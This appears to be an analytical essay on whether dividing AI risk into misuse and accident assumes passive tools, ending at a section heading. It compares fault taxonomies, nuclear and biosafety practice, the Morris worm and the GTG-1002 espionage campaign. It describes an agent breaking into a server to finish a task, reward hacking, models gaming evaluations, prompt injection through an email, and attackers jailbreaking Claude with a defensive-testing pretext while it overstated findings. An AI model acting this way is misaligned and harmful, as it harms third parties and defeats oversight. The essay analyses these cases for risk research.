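# Whether the misuse versus accident taxonomy of AI risk presupposes passive artifacts

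## Misuse, accident and the question of systems with aims of their own

People who study or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often sort its risks into two classes, misuse and accident. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause, as when a swindler has a chatbot write fraudulent letters. Accident is harm that results from a system's behaviour but that neither its designers nor its users intended, such as a collision between a self-driving car and a cyclist. This two-way division seems at first to cover every case, since any harm is either intended by somebody or not.

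The categories of misuse and accident would also suffice for chainsaws and chemical plants, which have no aims of their own. Some AI systems do have aims, at least in a modest sense of the word. Such a system can cause harm because the harm furthers its aims, even though no person wanted it. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether dividing risks into misuse and accident assumes that the system has no aims, and about how much that assumption would matter.

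### How the division spread

Two documents from 2016 brought the division into discussions of AI policy. In one, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky explained why the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, would make AI a major priority that year. He distinguished "misuse risks", in which authoritarians, terrorists or other power-seekers obtain an enormously powerful technology, from "accident risks", which included the possibility of an autonomous system "optimizing for a problematic goal". He also listed "other risks", such as inequality through automation, to which he expected to give less attention. The accident class therefore already included systems with goals when the division was new, which complicates any claim that the people who used it had only inert tools in mind.

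In the other document, a research paper titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) defined accidents by what the designer had in mind and set out five practical research problems on accident risk. They remarked that public discussion often used "AI safety" to mean work on accident risk alone.

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) offered a finer classification, which distinguished external causes of danger (on purpose, by mistake, or from the system's surroundings) from internal causes, which it labelled "independently". But in 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* called the simpler division into misuse and accident "a prevailing approach in the field", and argued for adding a structural perspective to it.

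Structural risk is harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, and that no single actor could have prevented by behaving differently. This addition to the taxonomy caught on quickly. In 2022, *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a paper on the European Union's AI law, listed accident, misuse and structural risks and explained each only in a footnote.

Misalignment, roughly the pursuit of objectives that a system's developer did not intend, has a less settled place in these taxonomies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), separates it from honest mistakes and so lists four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by who or what is primarily responsible, into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. *Misalignment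 or misuse?*, by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), focuses on misalignment and misuse and finds them in tension, because a system that reliably does what people want can also do what malicious people want. In a talk titled *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a researcher who had worked on the subject at OpenAI observed that his fellow speakers disagreed about whether there were three or four types of AI risk, but that they all included misuse and misalignment.

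The older pattern is still in official use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, divides risks into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions are what others call accidents, and they include loss of control over AI systems as well as fabricated facts and faulty code.

### Agents, objectives and misalignment

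The developer of an AI system is the organisation that builds it, and the user is the person or organisation that gives it tasks. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little human direction. For example, an agent asked to repair a program may open the files, change them, run the tests, read the error messages and try another fix without a person approving each step.

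An objective is an outcome that a system's behaviour aims at, in the sense that the system changes what it does when another route to the outcome works better. One can check for this by blocking a route. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow will not look for other ways of hitting pedestrians once its engineers repair the camera. But an agent that needs a file and finds the folder locked may well look for another copy, or for the password. This definition does not require consciousness. Bengio and colleagues likewise define the capabilities they associate with loss of control, including deception, by the system's observable outputs and their effects, and make no assumption about whether the system experiences anything.

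A system's objectives can come from the user's task or the developer's training, and Bengio and colleagues describe two ways they can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the developer or user supplies an objective that only approximates the intended one. In one experiment, researchers gave AI systems feedback on their answers, and the systems became better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct without becoming better at giving correct answers. In goal misgeneralisation, the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, then moved the coin. The agent could still move through the level competently, but it walked past the coin to the old spot, pursuing a goal that nobody had intended.

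That is misalignment, though authors define it differently. Bengio and colleagues define it as a propensity to act against the intentions, values or norms of humans, who may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Shah and colleagues require that the system *knowingly* cause harm against the developer's intent, and they classify the harm as a mistake if the system did not know that its outputs would lead to it. But they use "knowingly" very broadly, to include cases where the model has learned a bias as a kind of instinct or where training has led it to believe that some harmful action is good.

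Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised this worry long before the present technology existed. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an active form, in which systems undermine the people who oversee them, from a passive form, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that they gradually lose control. The active form requires capable systems, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Misalignment is one source of this propensity, but someone could also instruct a system to escape control, in which case the same outcome would begin as misuse.

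### Five cases

Five cases show where the sorting is easy and where it becomes awkward.

1. A man has a language model write messages in which he poses as a bank, and he sends them to pensioners. The model does what he asks, and some of the pensioners lose their savings.
2. A self-driving car misreads a pedestrian as part of the background and does not brake. Nobody wanted the collision, and it did nothing to bring the car nearer its destination.
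3. An office cleaning robot earns reward for seeing no mess. It covers the mess with a sheet that its camera cannot see through, and the reward arrives just as it would have after an hour of scrubbing.
4. A firm gives an AI agent an ordinary task, and the agent breaks into another company's server because something stored there helps with the task. Nobody told it to break in, and nobody at either company wanted it to.
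5. Competing firms hand one decision after another to AI agents, since any firm that holds back falls behind. In the end no firm or government can reverse the arrangement, although no single handover looked like the fatal one.

The fraud is misuse by any definition. The car collision is an accident, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe use a self-driving collision of this sort as their prototype of one. The robot, which comes from Amodei and colleagues, fits less easily. They use it to illustrate accident risk, and nobody intended it to cover the mess, but it did very well at what its reward measured. The break-in adds an outside victim. It has most elements of a crime, including a target and something to be gained, but no human wanted it done.

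One way to distinguish the cases is to ask how removing the harm would affect the system's objective. Avoiding the collision would improve the car's journey, while avoiding the break-in would make the agent's task harder. The handover of decisions differs from both because each agent involved may do exactly what its firm intends. It fits the passive form of loss of control, and people introduced the category of structural risk for cases like it.

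### What "presuppose" could mean

A passive artifact is a made thing that causes harm only through someone's use of it or its own failure, never because the harm serves an objective it pursues. To say that the division between misuse and accident presupposes passive artifacts is to say that it works properly only for such things, but a classification can fail in more than one way.

Suppose a clinic's admission form has two boxes for the cause of an injury, "inflicted by another person" and "accident", and a patient comes in with a dog bite. The receptionist may complain that the form has no box for dogs. Or she may tick "accident", and a doctor who reads the form later may picture a fall. Or everyone at the clinic may know that "accident" includes dog bites, and the problem arises only when the patient is given the standard accident leaflet, which covers handrails and wet floors.

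Each of these complaints has a counterpart for AI. The gap claim is that dividing risk into misuse and accident leaves out harm that a system aims to cause. The misdescription claim is that the division covers such harm but puts it in a misleading category. The remedy claim is that the category is adequate, but the remedies people attach to it assume a passive system. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two, and different evidence bears on each.

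Whether the taxonomy leaves a gap depends on how its terms are defined. If only human intentions count, the break-in is an accident, because no human intended it, and the two categories cover every case. Rob Bensinger defended the division this way in the discussion of Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), a post about existential risk, or risk on the scale of human extinction. He distinguished very bad outcomes that the developers intended from those they did not. He would even count it as an accident if a would-be dictator failed to align his system, since the dictator's aims make no difference if he cannot direct the system.

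On that understanding the gap claim is false, because the two-way division does have a category for the break-in. The claim has some force only if a system's own aims can count as intentions, which at least one large classification allows. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and coded them separately by the entity that causes the harm (human, AI or other) and by intent, where "intentional" means that the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Under this scheme the break-in can count as intentional harm by an AI system, whereas the two-way division puts it in the same category as the car crash. The two-way division therefore loses information, but that is a lesser fault than having no category for the case.

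The misdescription claim is about what people take the word "accident" to imply, but much of the existing argument over the word isn't about passivity. Krueger objected mainly to treating every risk as either an accident or misuse. He also argued that "accident" excuses developers by making a painfully obvious risk sound unpredictable. Several readers disagreed that the word has this effect. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Steven Byrnes cited the commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, which assigned plenty of blame. One can agree with either side without taking a view on whether the word hides a system's aims.

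That second question came up more directly in the replies to another 2023 forum post, *Proposal*, which recommended "accident risk" as the public name for the danger from unaligned AI. *Proposal* compared the danger to an accident with heavy machinery. It argued that the comparison would discourage people from projecting human desires onto AI, which is "just a machine after all", and would bring in the stricter habits that society already has for dangerous machines. One reader replied that the situation sounded to him more like war, because the other side's agency made it frightening. The post thus openly treats AI as passive, and the reader objects to that assumption. However, two people's comments in a forum thread are weak evidence of how policymakers in general understand the word "accident".

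The remedy claim depends less on what the categories are called than on what people do after sorting a risk into one. Shah and colleagues divide risks partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because different actors call for different countermeasures. Where there is no adversary, they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well for AI mistakes as for human ones. For a misaligned system, they propose that the developer treat it as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring its actions.

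Engineers can learn how a brake will perform by testing it because a brake does not behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues found that AI models had more commonly begun to distinguish test settings from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a good test result may be weaker evidence of later behaviour for a model than for a brake. A developer could correctly classify the break-in as an accident under the definition and then rely on testing, which such a system can defeat.

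Even so, the remedy claim does not show that a new class is needed. *Reframing AGI Threat Models* argued that measures against misuse and misalignment are largely the same, because monitoring users requires much the same apparatus as monitoring AI systems, and finding a backdoor someone planted in a model is technically close to finding a model that will change its behavior on its own. If this is right, many of the tools for dealing with the break-in already exist, and developers built them with human wrongdoers in mind.

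## How earlier technologies separated malicious from accidental harm

Engineers sorted harms by intention long before anyone wrote about AI policy. They usually call protection against accidents safety and protection against attackers security, and in many industries different specialists handle each. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Safety and Security* (Karanikas, 2018) cites Young and Leveson, who describe safety experts as trying to prevent unintentional actions by benevolent actors and security experts as managing intentional acts by malevolent ones.

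That description leaves out the common case of someone who does a harmful thing on purpose without wishing anybody harm, such as a nurse who props open a fire door to let in some air. The AI agent in the fourth case above, which breaks into another company's server for a file, looks at first like another example. Whether the older frameworks cover it depends on whose intentions they count.

### The fault taxonomy of 2004

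In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) tried to give engineers one vocabulary for everything that can go wrong with computers. They define a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in a bank's computer, the ray is the fault, the wrong balance in memory is the error, and the failure occurs when a customer's statement shows the wrong balance.

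Specialists in fault tolerance began work on this vocabulary in 1980 but did not add a class of malicious faults until a 1992 book. By 2004 they thought that their field had addressed only part of the problem while it was limited to nonmalicious faults.

An engineer classifies a fault from eight viewpoints, each with two classes. The table shows one way to classify the agent's break-in from all eight, treating the breached server as the system that suffers the fault.

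| Viewpoint | The two classes | The break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of creation or occurrence | Development or operational | Operational |
| System boundaries | Internal or external | External |
| Phenomenological cause | Natural or human-made | Human-made, since it is not natural |
| Dimension | Hardware or software | Software |
| Objective | Malicious or nonmalicious | Nonmalicious, if only human aims count |
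| Intent | Deliberate or nondeliberate | Depends on whose decision counts |
| Capability | Accidental or incompetence | A matter for an inquiry |
| Persistence | Permanent or transient | Transient, if the agent leaves nothing behind |

Eight viewpoints with two classes each would give 256 combinations, but many of these make no sense. Avizienis and colleagues found 31 likely ones and allowed that others might turn up. They class 5 of the 31 as natural faults, such as those from radiation or decaying hardware, and the other 26 as human-made. Six of the human-made classes are malicious. Two of these arise during development, such as when a programmer plants a logic bomb, and four arise during use, including intrusion attempts, viruses and worms. The other 20 human-made classes are nonmalicious, and half of those are deliberate.

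The scheme separates malicious from nonmalicious faults by the objective of the developer or of the humans who interact with the system, so every malicious class is human-made. Under the same scheme, natural faults cannot be classified by objective, intent or capability, yet the list of nonmalicious classes includes numbers 7 to 21, five of which (11 to 15) are natural. *Dependability and its Threats*, a set of slides on the scheme by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, also labels natural faults nonmalicious in its matrix. This small inconsistency suggests that "nonmalicious" is a default for any fault that no human meant to cause harm, whether the source was a tired operator or a solar flare.

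"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" divides nonmalicious human-made faults into accidental faults and incompetence faults, so a fault can be nonmalicious and still blameworthy. People usually regard mistakes and bad decisions as accidental if nobody was malicious, but the paper notes that some very harmful ones come from people who lack the competence for their job. It expects a board of inquiry or a court to settle the serious cases. A whole organisation can also be incompetent in this sense, and the paper's example is the failed replacement for the American air traffic control system, which wasted $1.5 billion. Krueger's complaint that the word "accident" excuses AI developers would have less force against a scheme with a separate class for incompetence, which the two-way division of AI risk lacks.

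The break-in must count as human-made, since it is not a natural fault and people built the agent and gave it the task. None of them had a malicious objective, so it falls among the nonmalicious software faults that arise during use, classes 26 to 31, which also include simple input mistakes.

Other passages in the same paper support the opposite view. Avizienis and colleagues list intruders among the things that a system may encounter during use. They define intruders as malicious entities, "humans and other systems", that attempt to exceed their authority and, for example, reach confidential information. One of their examples is malicious software. An agent that breaks into a server to read a file behaves just as an intruder does, but it is harder to say whether the agent is malicious. In 2004, malicious software was software that a malicious person had written or sent, so the malice could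 be traced to that person, whereas there is no such person behind the agent.

An agent that gets round a lock to finish its work may fit better among the deliberate nonmalicious faults, classes 29 to 31. These cover cases where an operator acts to overcome an unforeseen situation, or deliberately violates a procedure without realising what damage may follow. The agent resembles that operator in many ways, and the fault taxonomy allows a system's users and administrators to be other systems. But these are still classes of human-made faults, so putting the agent there means treating its choice as if a person had made it. It is then hard to explain why no choice by an agent could ever count as malicious.

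The analysis could also start from the agent instead of the server. The firm wanted an ordinary job done, but the agent committed a burglary, so its service failed. If the agent's instructions allowed for the burglary, then in this scheme the cause would count as a specification fault, which people may recognise only after they see the consequences. The agent's failure then becomes an external fault for the server, since a failure in one system can cause a fault in another. This is a good account, and it directs attention to people who could have written better instructions. But it would also fit a program that emailed the wrong file because of an indexing error, since it doesn't record that the agent was trying to get the file.

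The classification has some practical importance because people use such totals to decide what to protect against. The slides reproduce a 2003 survey by Ernst & Young, an accounting firm, in which nonmalicious faults made up 81% and malicious ones 19%. An agent's break-in would be counted as nonmalicious, along with natural disasters and software failures. Yet firms buy the defences most likely to have stopped it, such as access controls, largely to guard against malicious faults.

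Avizienis and colleagues wrote that some future challenges might come as "emergent properties" once systems grow too complex for people to comprehend. Their example was HAL, the computer that turns on a spaceship's crew in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They listed new forms of malice separately and attributed these to "the dark side of human nature". They therefore treated a machine with murderous plans as a problem of complexity, though the HAL reference is a passing joke in an introduction and can't support much.

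### Inside and outside the system

A simpler framework, SEMA (System, Environment, Malicious, Accidental), considers the direction in which harm travels. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) compared what people in the power grid, nuclear power and telecommunications mean by "safety" and "security", and found inconsistencies and overlaps. As Karanikas describes it, SEMA combines the distinction between malicious and accidental risks with one between the system and its environment. In the standard cases, security risks are malicious, originate in the environment and threaten the system, while safety risks are accidental, arise in the system and threaten the environment.

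Bloomfield and Rushby use an even shorter version when they write about AI safety frameworks. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on Chinese terms for safety and security, reports that in their version safety is about the harm a system does to its environment, and security is about the harm the environment does to the system. According to the paper, this is not a complete definition. Their version still classifies the break-in clearly, as a safety problem for the firm that runs the agent and a security problem for the firm that owns the server. It avoids the question of what the agent intended only because it leaves out malice.

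SEMA retains malice as a criterion, and malicious harm can also pass from the system to its environment. Such harm requires a malicious party, and with older technologies one looks for a person who has taken over the system or who belongs to it. Karanikas criticises SEMA for neglecting people who belong to the system, and mentions the two bodyguards who assassinated Indira Gandhi in 1984. He also discusses Germanwings flight 9525, which its co-pilot crashed deliberately. If the system is the aircraft and its crew, the malicious party was part of the system, and Karanikas finds it strange that investigators still treated the crash as a safety event.

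In the break-in, nobody at the agent's firm wanted the server breached. An investigator could therefore call the event an accident, like a burst boiler, or name the agent itself as the malicious party. SEMA, as Karanikas presents it, does not rule out the second answer, though nobody would have reason to consider it for a power grid.

Karanikas classes an event as a security matter if someone intended the harmful outcome, and as a safety matter if no one did. He argues that intended *actions* are a poor guide because many accidents begin with a deliberate action that turns out to be wrong. He describes the agents whose intentions count as "typically humans", which leaves some room for other kinds. If an AI agent gains unauthorised access to a company's file to complete a task, his criterion gives different answers depending on how the outcome is described. The agent intended to get the file,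 and the unauthorised access itself harms the company. It did not intend the company's repair bill, which did nothing for its task, but a burglar who wants only the silver is still a burglar even though he does not intend the householder to lose sleep.

A definition of security can also ignore motive entirely. Karanikas reports that ABB, an engineering company, counts illegal or unwanted penetration and inappropriate access to confidential information as security problems, whether or not anybody intended them. This existing industrial definition covers an AI agent that breaks into servers, but it also covers an employee who opens a confidential folder by mistake.

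### Nuclear plants and laboratories

Official definitions in the nuclear industry also draw the line at human malice. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines nuclear safety as achieving proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and mitigating their consequences, to protect people and the environment from radiation. It defines nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage, unauthorised access and other malicious acts. The agency concedes in its safety glossary that the line is inexact, explaining that security generally concerns malicious or negligent actions by humans, while safety concerns harm from radiation whatever the cause. An event that no human caused through malice or negligence would therefore fall under safety by default, much as it would in the fault taxonomy.

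Nuclear safety, which deals with accidents, and nuclear security, which deals with malicious acts, have a lot in common. IRSN, the French institute for radiation protection and nuclear safety, listed similar design principles in both, including defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection in case one fails. It also noted that operators and the state divide responsibility differently in the two fields.

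Safety and security differ more in their methods of analysis. According to *Safety Versus Security*, a paper on nuclear risk analysis, safety analysts typically begin with accidental events such as equipment failure, natural disasters or human error, and they often study one system at a time. Security analysts begin with malicious acts by an intelligent adversary. They assume that the adversary will change the system and that their measures cannot entirely prevent this. An engineer can estimate a pump's failure rate from the record of similar pumps, but a saboteur will look for a pump she has neglected, and will look for another if she reinforces it.

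Measures that guard against accidents can be wrong for attacks, and vice versa. Ruault, Kolski and colleagues (2016), in *Résilience intégrée de la sécurité et de la sûreté des systèmes*, borrow an example from Piètre-Cambacédès about the doors of a building, which should stay open in an accident so that people can get out but shut in an attack so that intruders cannot get in. *Two sides of the same coin*, a study of how safety and security interact, traces broader tensions of this sort to three paradoxes: trust against distrust, transparency against confidentiality, and enabling movement against restricting it. A plant that wants to learn from its mistakes has to let its staff discuss them openly, but a saboteur could exploit what they say.

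Laboratories that handle pathogens make a similar distinction between biosafety and biosecurity. The World Health Organization's laboratory biosafety manual describes biosafety as the containment practices that prevent unintentional exposure to pathogens or their accidental release. Biosecurity covers measures against their loss, theft, misuse, diversion or intentional release. Unlike the others, loss can be accidental, but it is presumably included because someone could find a lost vial and misuse it.

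Farmers and vets use "biosecurity" more loosely, for any measure that keeps disease out of a herd. They put up fences and disinfect boots, mostly against diseases that nobody is spreading deliberately.

### Things that spread by themselves

People distinguish misuse from accident even with germs, which multiply, pass from host to host, and evolve resistance to drugs. Activity alone therefore does not undermine the distinction, which depends on what humans intended. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. In 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The same species of bacterium had the same effect on victims' lungs in both cases, but the first release was an accident, regardless of the facility's purpose, and the second was misuse because somebody sent the spores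 deliberately.

Outside the laboratory, health and defence agencies commonly classify biological threats as natural, accidental or deliberate, because most outbreaks begin without malice or error. The fault taxonomy of Avizienis and colleagues also includes natural faults. AI systems do not occur in nature, so anyone classifying AI risks can drop the natural category and keep the other two. But the natural category was the only one in these older schemes defined without reference to what a person meant to do or failed to do.

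Drug resistance is a harder case, because bacteria seem to pass the route-blocking test for an objective. An antibiotic blocks one route, and the bacteria may later have a way around it. This happens through selection, without planning. Most of the bacteria die, a few survive because they happen to carry a protective mutation, and their descendants take over. The population can use only the routes that chance variation supplies, and each step has to be good enough for survival when it occurs. An AI agent, by contrast, can compare several routes before it tries any, and choose one whose benefit comes ten steps later.

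Because bacteria can become resistant to antibiotics, hospitals monitor for resistance and hold some antibiotics in reserve so that bacteria have less chance to adapt to them. A leaking pipe requires no such precaution because it doesn't adapt to repairs. Doctors could respond to a hazard that adapts without renaming the categories of accident and misuse, which is some support for the view that the remedies matter more than the labels.

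The Morris worm is an example from computing and, unlike most germs, was man-made. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. It exploited flaws in common network software, guessed passwords, and took advantage of computers that trusted one another. Morris had the program check whether a machine already carried a copy. Because an administrator could have defeated this check by faking a "yes", Morris also had the program ignore that answer one time in seven. This was far too often, and copies piled up until machines became unusable. A common estimate is that the worm reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the network at the time.

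No one steered the worm once it was loose, and Morris could not call it back. If one method of entry failed, it tried another, but only from a list Morris had written. Once administrators closed those holes, the worm had no other way in. The damage did not help it spread, because an overloaded machine is a poor base for infecting others and the slowdown alerted people to the worm.

A jury convicted Morris in 1990 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for releasing the worm. An appeals court upheld the conviction the next year, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended to access the computers without authorisation, but not that he intended the damage. His case thus involved both misuse and accident, since he intended the intrusion but not the overload. The court could separate the two because both depended on what Morris intended. Avizienis and colleagues classify worms in general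 as malicious logic, which fits the intrusion better than the overload.

Germs and the worm have a kind of independence. They keep working when nobody attends to them, they reach places nobody chose, and the person who released them may be unable to stop them. An agent with an objective can have all of these properties. It can also search for a new way to reach a particular outcome after somebody has blocked the old one, using methods nobody gave it for that purpose. It need not spread to do this. The agent in the fourth case broke into a single server and might have stopped there once it had what it needed.

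### What would justify carrying the division over to AI

The philosopher John D. Norton's material theory of induction helps to assess what all these precedents are worth. It holds that an inductive inference is never good merely because of its form. A chemist who finds that some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C may infer that all samples do. If she finds that some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, she may not infer that all wax does, although the inference has the same form. A fact about the domain justifies the inference about bismuth: samples of a chemical element generally agree in their physical properties. No such fact supports the inference about wax, because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

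One argument for applying the categories of malicious and accidental harm to AI is that they worked well enough for nuclear plants, laboratories and computer networks. The categories themselves apply to AI without any induction, because either some human intended a given harm or none did, whether it involves an AI agent or a boiler. But people also expect testing and failure rates to deal with the unintended harms, and guards and locks to deal with the intended ones. That expectation is based on induction from earlier technologies. Extending it to AI requires a fact about AI systems that justifies the generalization, as the uniformity of chemical elements justifies generalizing from one sample of an element to others.

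In a nuclear power station, only people, or things people have sent, look for ways around the safeguards. If no human intends harm, the analyst can assume that the hazard will not search for gaps and that her failure rates will stay accurate. Bacteria strain this assumption, but they adapt by trial and error, and doctors can monitor that adaptation. The Morris worm had a human intruder behind it and used a fixed list of techniques. These cases suggest that the distinction between malicious and accidental harm, along with the remedies for each, could be applied to AI if AI systems did not search for ways around a safeguard unless a human wanted them to.

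This is plausible for many systems. A program that mistakes a tumour for a shadow is not trying to get past the radiologist, and hospitals can test it much as they test other equipment. It is false for the agent in the fourth case, because the server's lock was a safeguard and the agent got round it although nobody wanted it to. Ordinary accident prevention might still work on such an agent, but a good record with pumps and boilers is no reason to expect that it will. The evidence would have to come from the behaviour of AI agents.

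## Misuse and harm done by an agent on a user's behalf

Misuse begins with a person who wants to do harm, so it looks easier to classify than an accident, because nobody has to work out whether the machine had aims of its own. A person who uses an AI agent can supply a harmful aim and leave the agent to find the means. Whether all the resulting harm is misuse depends partly on how one defines the word, and definitions differ.

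### Two definitions

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", wording they take from a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. The definition excludes accidents and incompetent use. They concede that misuse is a contentious and political concept because people disagree about which outcomes are harmful, so they limit themselves to cases that large parts of society would regard as harmful. One of their examples is the Chinese government's use of AI surveillance to persecute the Uyghurs.

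An official who runs such a system may believe that he is preventing terrorism, but he still misuses AI under this definition because he intends the detentions, whether or not he thinks of them as harm. A factory owner who uses AI to raise output, knowing that more smoke will drift over the town, does not misuse it under this definition, because the smoke is not his goal. Krueger thinks that most people who might contribute to an AI catastrophe are more like the factory owner. He argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people would accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit, and that "misuse" wrongly suggests a supervillain.

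Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user intentionally using an AI system to cause harm "against the intent of the developer". They describe this as similar to the 2018 report's "malicious use", but the passage they quote from that report does not mention the developer's intent. The added condition makes no difference when the user is an ordinary swindler, but it matters when the developer or a state is the malicious party.

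| Who wants the harm | Anderljung and Hazell | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A customer who breaks the developer's rules | Misuse | Misuse |
| An employee of the developer who breaks company policy | Misuse | Misuse, if "the developer" means the company |
| The developer | Misuse | Not misuse |
| A state that builds its own system | Misuse | Not misuse, since the state is the developer |
| A state whose supplier approves of its purpose | Misuse | Not misuse |
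| A state that evades a foreign developer's ban | Misuse | Misuse |

A developer who builds a system to defraud people does not clearly fit into Shah and colleagues' scheme, since their other three risk areas also concern harm that the developer did not intend. This gap is consistent with their statement that the areas are not exhaustive, and it makes sense in a paper about what a developer can do to make its own systems safe. Google DeepMind can deny a hacker access to a dangerous model, but a company that wants to do harm will not restrict its own access.

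The omission matters more to everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung regard misuse by a system's designers as the most straightforward scenario, because designers know how to change the system's behaviour. They add that a malevolent government could force designers to do so. The wider definition is also better suited to asking whether the two-way division assumes passive artifacts, because the answer depends on whether a human wanted the harm, regardless of whether the developer disapproved.

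### What a clear case needs

The bank fraud described earlier has every element of a clear case of misuse: a person, a harmful intention, an instruction that expresses it, and a system that carries out the instruction. The swindler decides whom to cheat and how, and the language model only writes the messages. With an agent, any of these elements can be weak or missing.

Suppose a man tells an agent to ruin his former business partner, who runs a restaurant, without saying how. The agent posts false reviews, then breaks into the restaurant's booking system and cancels the reservations. The man had thought of neither method, but this is still misuse, just as it would be if he had hired a thug and let the thug choose the methods. The case is less clear if forty other restaurants share the booking system and lose their reservations too, because the man did not want that and the agent could have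 ruined his former partner without it.

The Morris worm also combined intended and unintended harm, but Morris wrote the faulty step himself, whereas here the agent chose it. The less the man specifies, the more of the harm will result from the agent's choices. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect agents to make misuse more severe, because an agent can pursue a dangerous objective autonomously once someone has set it.

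There may be no harmful intention at all. Shah and colleagues describe an AI system trained to trade on the stock market. Its developer rewards it for making money and penalizes it if it is caught trading on inside information, so the training rewards insider trading that goes unnoticed. Shah and colleagues suggest that training might even select for a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraud. A customer who asks such a system for a good return on her savings is making a lawful request, which is not misuse under either definition. Shah and colleagues class the scenario as misalignment, and in the two-way division it would be an accident.

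However, a customer can be more or less innocent. If the returns are implausibly good and she deliberately avoids asking about them, some courts would treat her ignorance much like knowledge. Agents may make this kind of ignorance easier to maintain, since a crooked human broker might confess. But the definitions of misuse require her to use the agent in order to break the law, not just to know that it probably does.

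In other cases, someone other than the user has the harmful intention. For example, a woman asks an agent to tidy her inbox, and an email from a stranger contains an instruction to forward her bank statements. The agent may comply, because a language model receives its user's instructions and the text it is working on in much the same form. This case has every element of misuse, but the user is the victim and the instruction came from the stranger.

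Anderljung and Hazell would count this as misuse if planting the line is a way of using the agent, and it seems reasonable to say that it is. Shah and colleagues' definition refers to a user, but they take "uses" to include asking and modifying, and the 2018 passage they quote explicitly covers anyone who "compromises an AI system" to undermine another's security. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that agents currently give attackers more openings than plain language models do, so such cases may become common.

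### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real case in which an agent did most of the work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it on 13 November. It named the group responsible GTG-1002 and assessed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group used Claude Code, an agent sold mainly to programmers, to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in a handful of cases.

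Anthropic estimated that Claude performed 80 to 90% of the campaign. Human operators stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per target. According to Anthropic's full report, the operators chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

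If one pairs low figures with low and high with high, the humans supplied about 3 to 5% of the working time in these examples. Anthropic's overall estimate of their share is 10 to 20% of the effort, which may include preparation that the examples leave out. These percentages depend heavily on what one counts. They also come from one company, which inferred them from the pace, volume and pattern of requests to its own model and could not see what else the attackers were doing.

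The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its statement that the AI made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack to say that it made thousands of requests, often several per second. The correction did not affect the estimated shares of the work. Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

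GTG-1002 is misuse under both definitions, because the attackers intended the theft and Anthropic did not want them to use its product for it. If the same group had used a model built by its own government, only the wider definition would cover the case. It is still misuse even though the agent did a large share of the work, just as someone who hires a removal firm is still the one moving house.

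There is also no sign that Claude had an aim of its own in the campaign. The attackers told it that it was helping a legitimate security company with defensive tests, and they gave it small tasks that each looked innocent. Claude pursued the objectives in those tasks, and the attackers used the results for a purpose they had concealed. The harm came from the attackers' use of Claude, as it could with a passive artifact, even though Claude worked for hours at a time. The category of misuse can therefore cover very active systems, provided that a person supplied the harmful aim.

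### Ngo's argument for dropping the distinction

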